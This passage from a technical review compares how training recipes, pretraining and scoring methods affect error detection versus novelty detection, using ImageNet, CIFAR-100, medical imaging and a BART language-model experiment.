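One likely reason for the smaller effects is that fine-tuning changed the network very little. The highest learning rate was one millionth, so every recipe probably preserved most of what the network had learned in pretraining. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also do not report how much results varied between runs on ImageNet, so differences of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence. But the decline in novelty detection with mixup, RegMixup and CutMix is larger and appears in all six comparisons.

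Part of RegMixup's damage again comes from the choice of score. Adding ReAct as a second score alongside MSP lowered combined AURC with near novelty from 168 to 146 for the standard network and from 169 to 141 for RegMixup, so RegMixup went from slightly worse than the standard network to better. As before, the two-score figures are best cases.

The other ImageNet experiment used DeiT-B, a smaller transformer, and compared scores without retraining it. Replacing MSP with energy worsened combined AURC from 241 to 356 with near novelty and from 98 to 214 with far novelty. On CIFAR-100, energy had improved the far-novelty figure. A score that suits a small convolutional network can therefore be a poor choice for a transformer.

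Neither experiment included OE or OpenMix. The DINOv3 results show that a pretrained network can improve at both tasks together, but they don't show what happens when it trains on outliers.

### More accurate networks, weaker novelty detection

Wang and colleagues found that more accurate networks detected novelty better on small datasets but worse on large ones.

In *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet in different ways, using 21 novelty scores and eight sets of novel images. According to the summary in Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), average novelty AUROC rose with accuracy from networks trained to resist deliberately altered images up to those trained with the original ResNet recipe. It then fell slightly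 for recipes such as mixup and CutMix that raise accuracy further. No score was best for every recipe.

This result agrees with the DINOv3 table and with Xiong and colleagues' analysis of newer torchvision networks. It extends the finding about mixed images to many more models, but it covers only novelty detection, so a recipe that slightly weakens novelty detection might improve the ranking of errors, worsen it or leave it unchanged.

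Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared scores on both tasks, using convolutional networks and fine-tuned transformers on four datasets, the largest of which was Tiny ImageNet. They used statistical tests to find groups of scores that performed equally well. Simple probability scores were best at detecting errors on both kinds of network. The best scores for detecting novelty depended on the network and on how far the novel images were from the known classes. On transformers, most of the best novelty scores measured how poorly the main directions of the training features could reconstruct an image's features.

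Shin and Kim report the same division on frozen ImageNet networks, where feature-based novelty scores ranked errors worse than MSP did. They also compared two fine-tuned versions of one transformer. Adding feature information to MSP raised error AUROC by 0.42 points for the version whose errors MSP ranked less well, and by 0.08 for the other. Fine-tuning can therefore change how much feature information improves on MSP, even within one architecture.

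### Pretraining does not merge the two tasks

Pretraining on more data gives a network richer features, which could in principle separate known images from novel ones well enough to remove the trade-off. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* estimates how well each network's features separate the two by training a linear classifier on features of both ImageNet images and novel ones. The classifier's AUROC on images it wasn't trained on indicates how much information is available to a novelty score.

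Even with the largest model of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, this classifier fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on near novelty. The paper calls the shortfall irreducible, which is too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might reduce it. Every practical score did worse than this classifier, because practical scores have to work without examples of the novel images.

ImageNet also contains many pictures with more than one reasonable label, such as a dog beside a ball. Networks are less certain about these pictures, and their uncertainty scores separated them from novel images with an AUROC of only about 60%. Low confidence is appropriate for error detection here, because the official label may be "ball" when the network predicts "dog", but it is a mistake for novelty detection, because both objects are known. The two ideal rules therefore conflict on naturally ambiguous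 images, and a larger network cannot remove that ambiguity.

### Medical images

A change of scanner or hospital can alter an image without introducing a new disease, so medical systems have to handle unfamiliar appearance as well as errors and novelty. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives images from different hospitals as a case where a correct diagnosis is often more useful than a warning. OE's loss of accuracy on unfamiliar-looking images would be especially harmful for such images.

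Li and colleagues cite a 2022 medical-imaging benchmark by Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker as evidence that better novelty detection does not necessarily mean better failure detection. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite two further medical benchmarks. In one, no confidence score beat MSP across all sources of failure. In the other, which tests novelty detection, feature-based scores did best. Medical images thus show the same division between scores as photographs. Because these findings concern the choice of score, they support using MSP for errors and a second score for novelty more than they support any training method.

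### Language models

The closest counterpart in language is training a model to answer "I don't know" to questions that have no answer. The unanswerable questions correspond to outliers, and "I don't know" corresponds to a reject class. Misclassification detection corresponds to ranking the model's right answers to answerable questions above its wrong ones.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* includes a language experiment, but it tests only novelty detection, on a model that was not trained to abstain. The model was BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right 96.3% of the time on familiar data. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, random scores would also accept 95% of unfamiliar ones. BART's uncertainty scores accepted over 95% of inputs from one unfamiliar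 dataset and over 92% from another.

The first dataset, SNLI, uses the same three labels as the training data, so accepting its sentences is not necessarily a failure. The second, QNLI, pairs questions with sentences that may answer them, which is closer to a new task. BART's high accuracy on familiar text did not help it recognise either dataset as new.

One could test for the trade-off by training two copies of a language model on the same answerable questions and adding unanswerable ones for only one copy. Comparing the copies' error AUROC on the answerable questions would show whether learning to abstain had changed how well confidence separates errors from correct answers. The comparison would have to include answerable questions to which the model replied "I don't know", because a model could otherwise appear to separate them better by declining the questions on which its confidence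 was least reliable.
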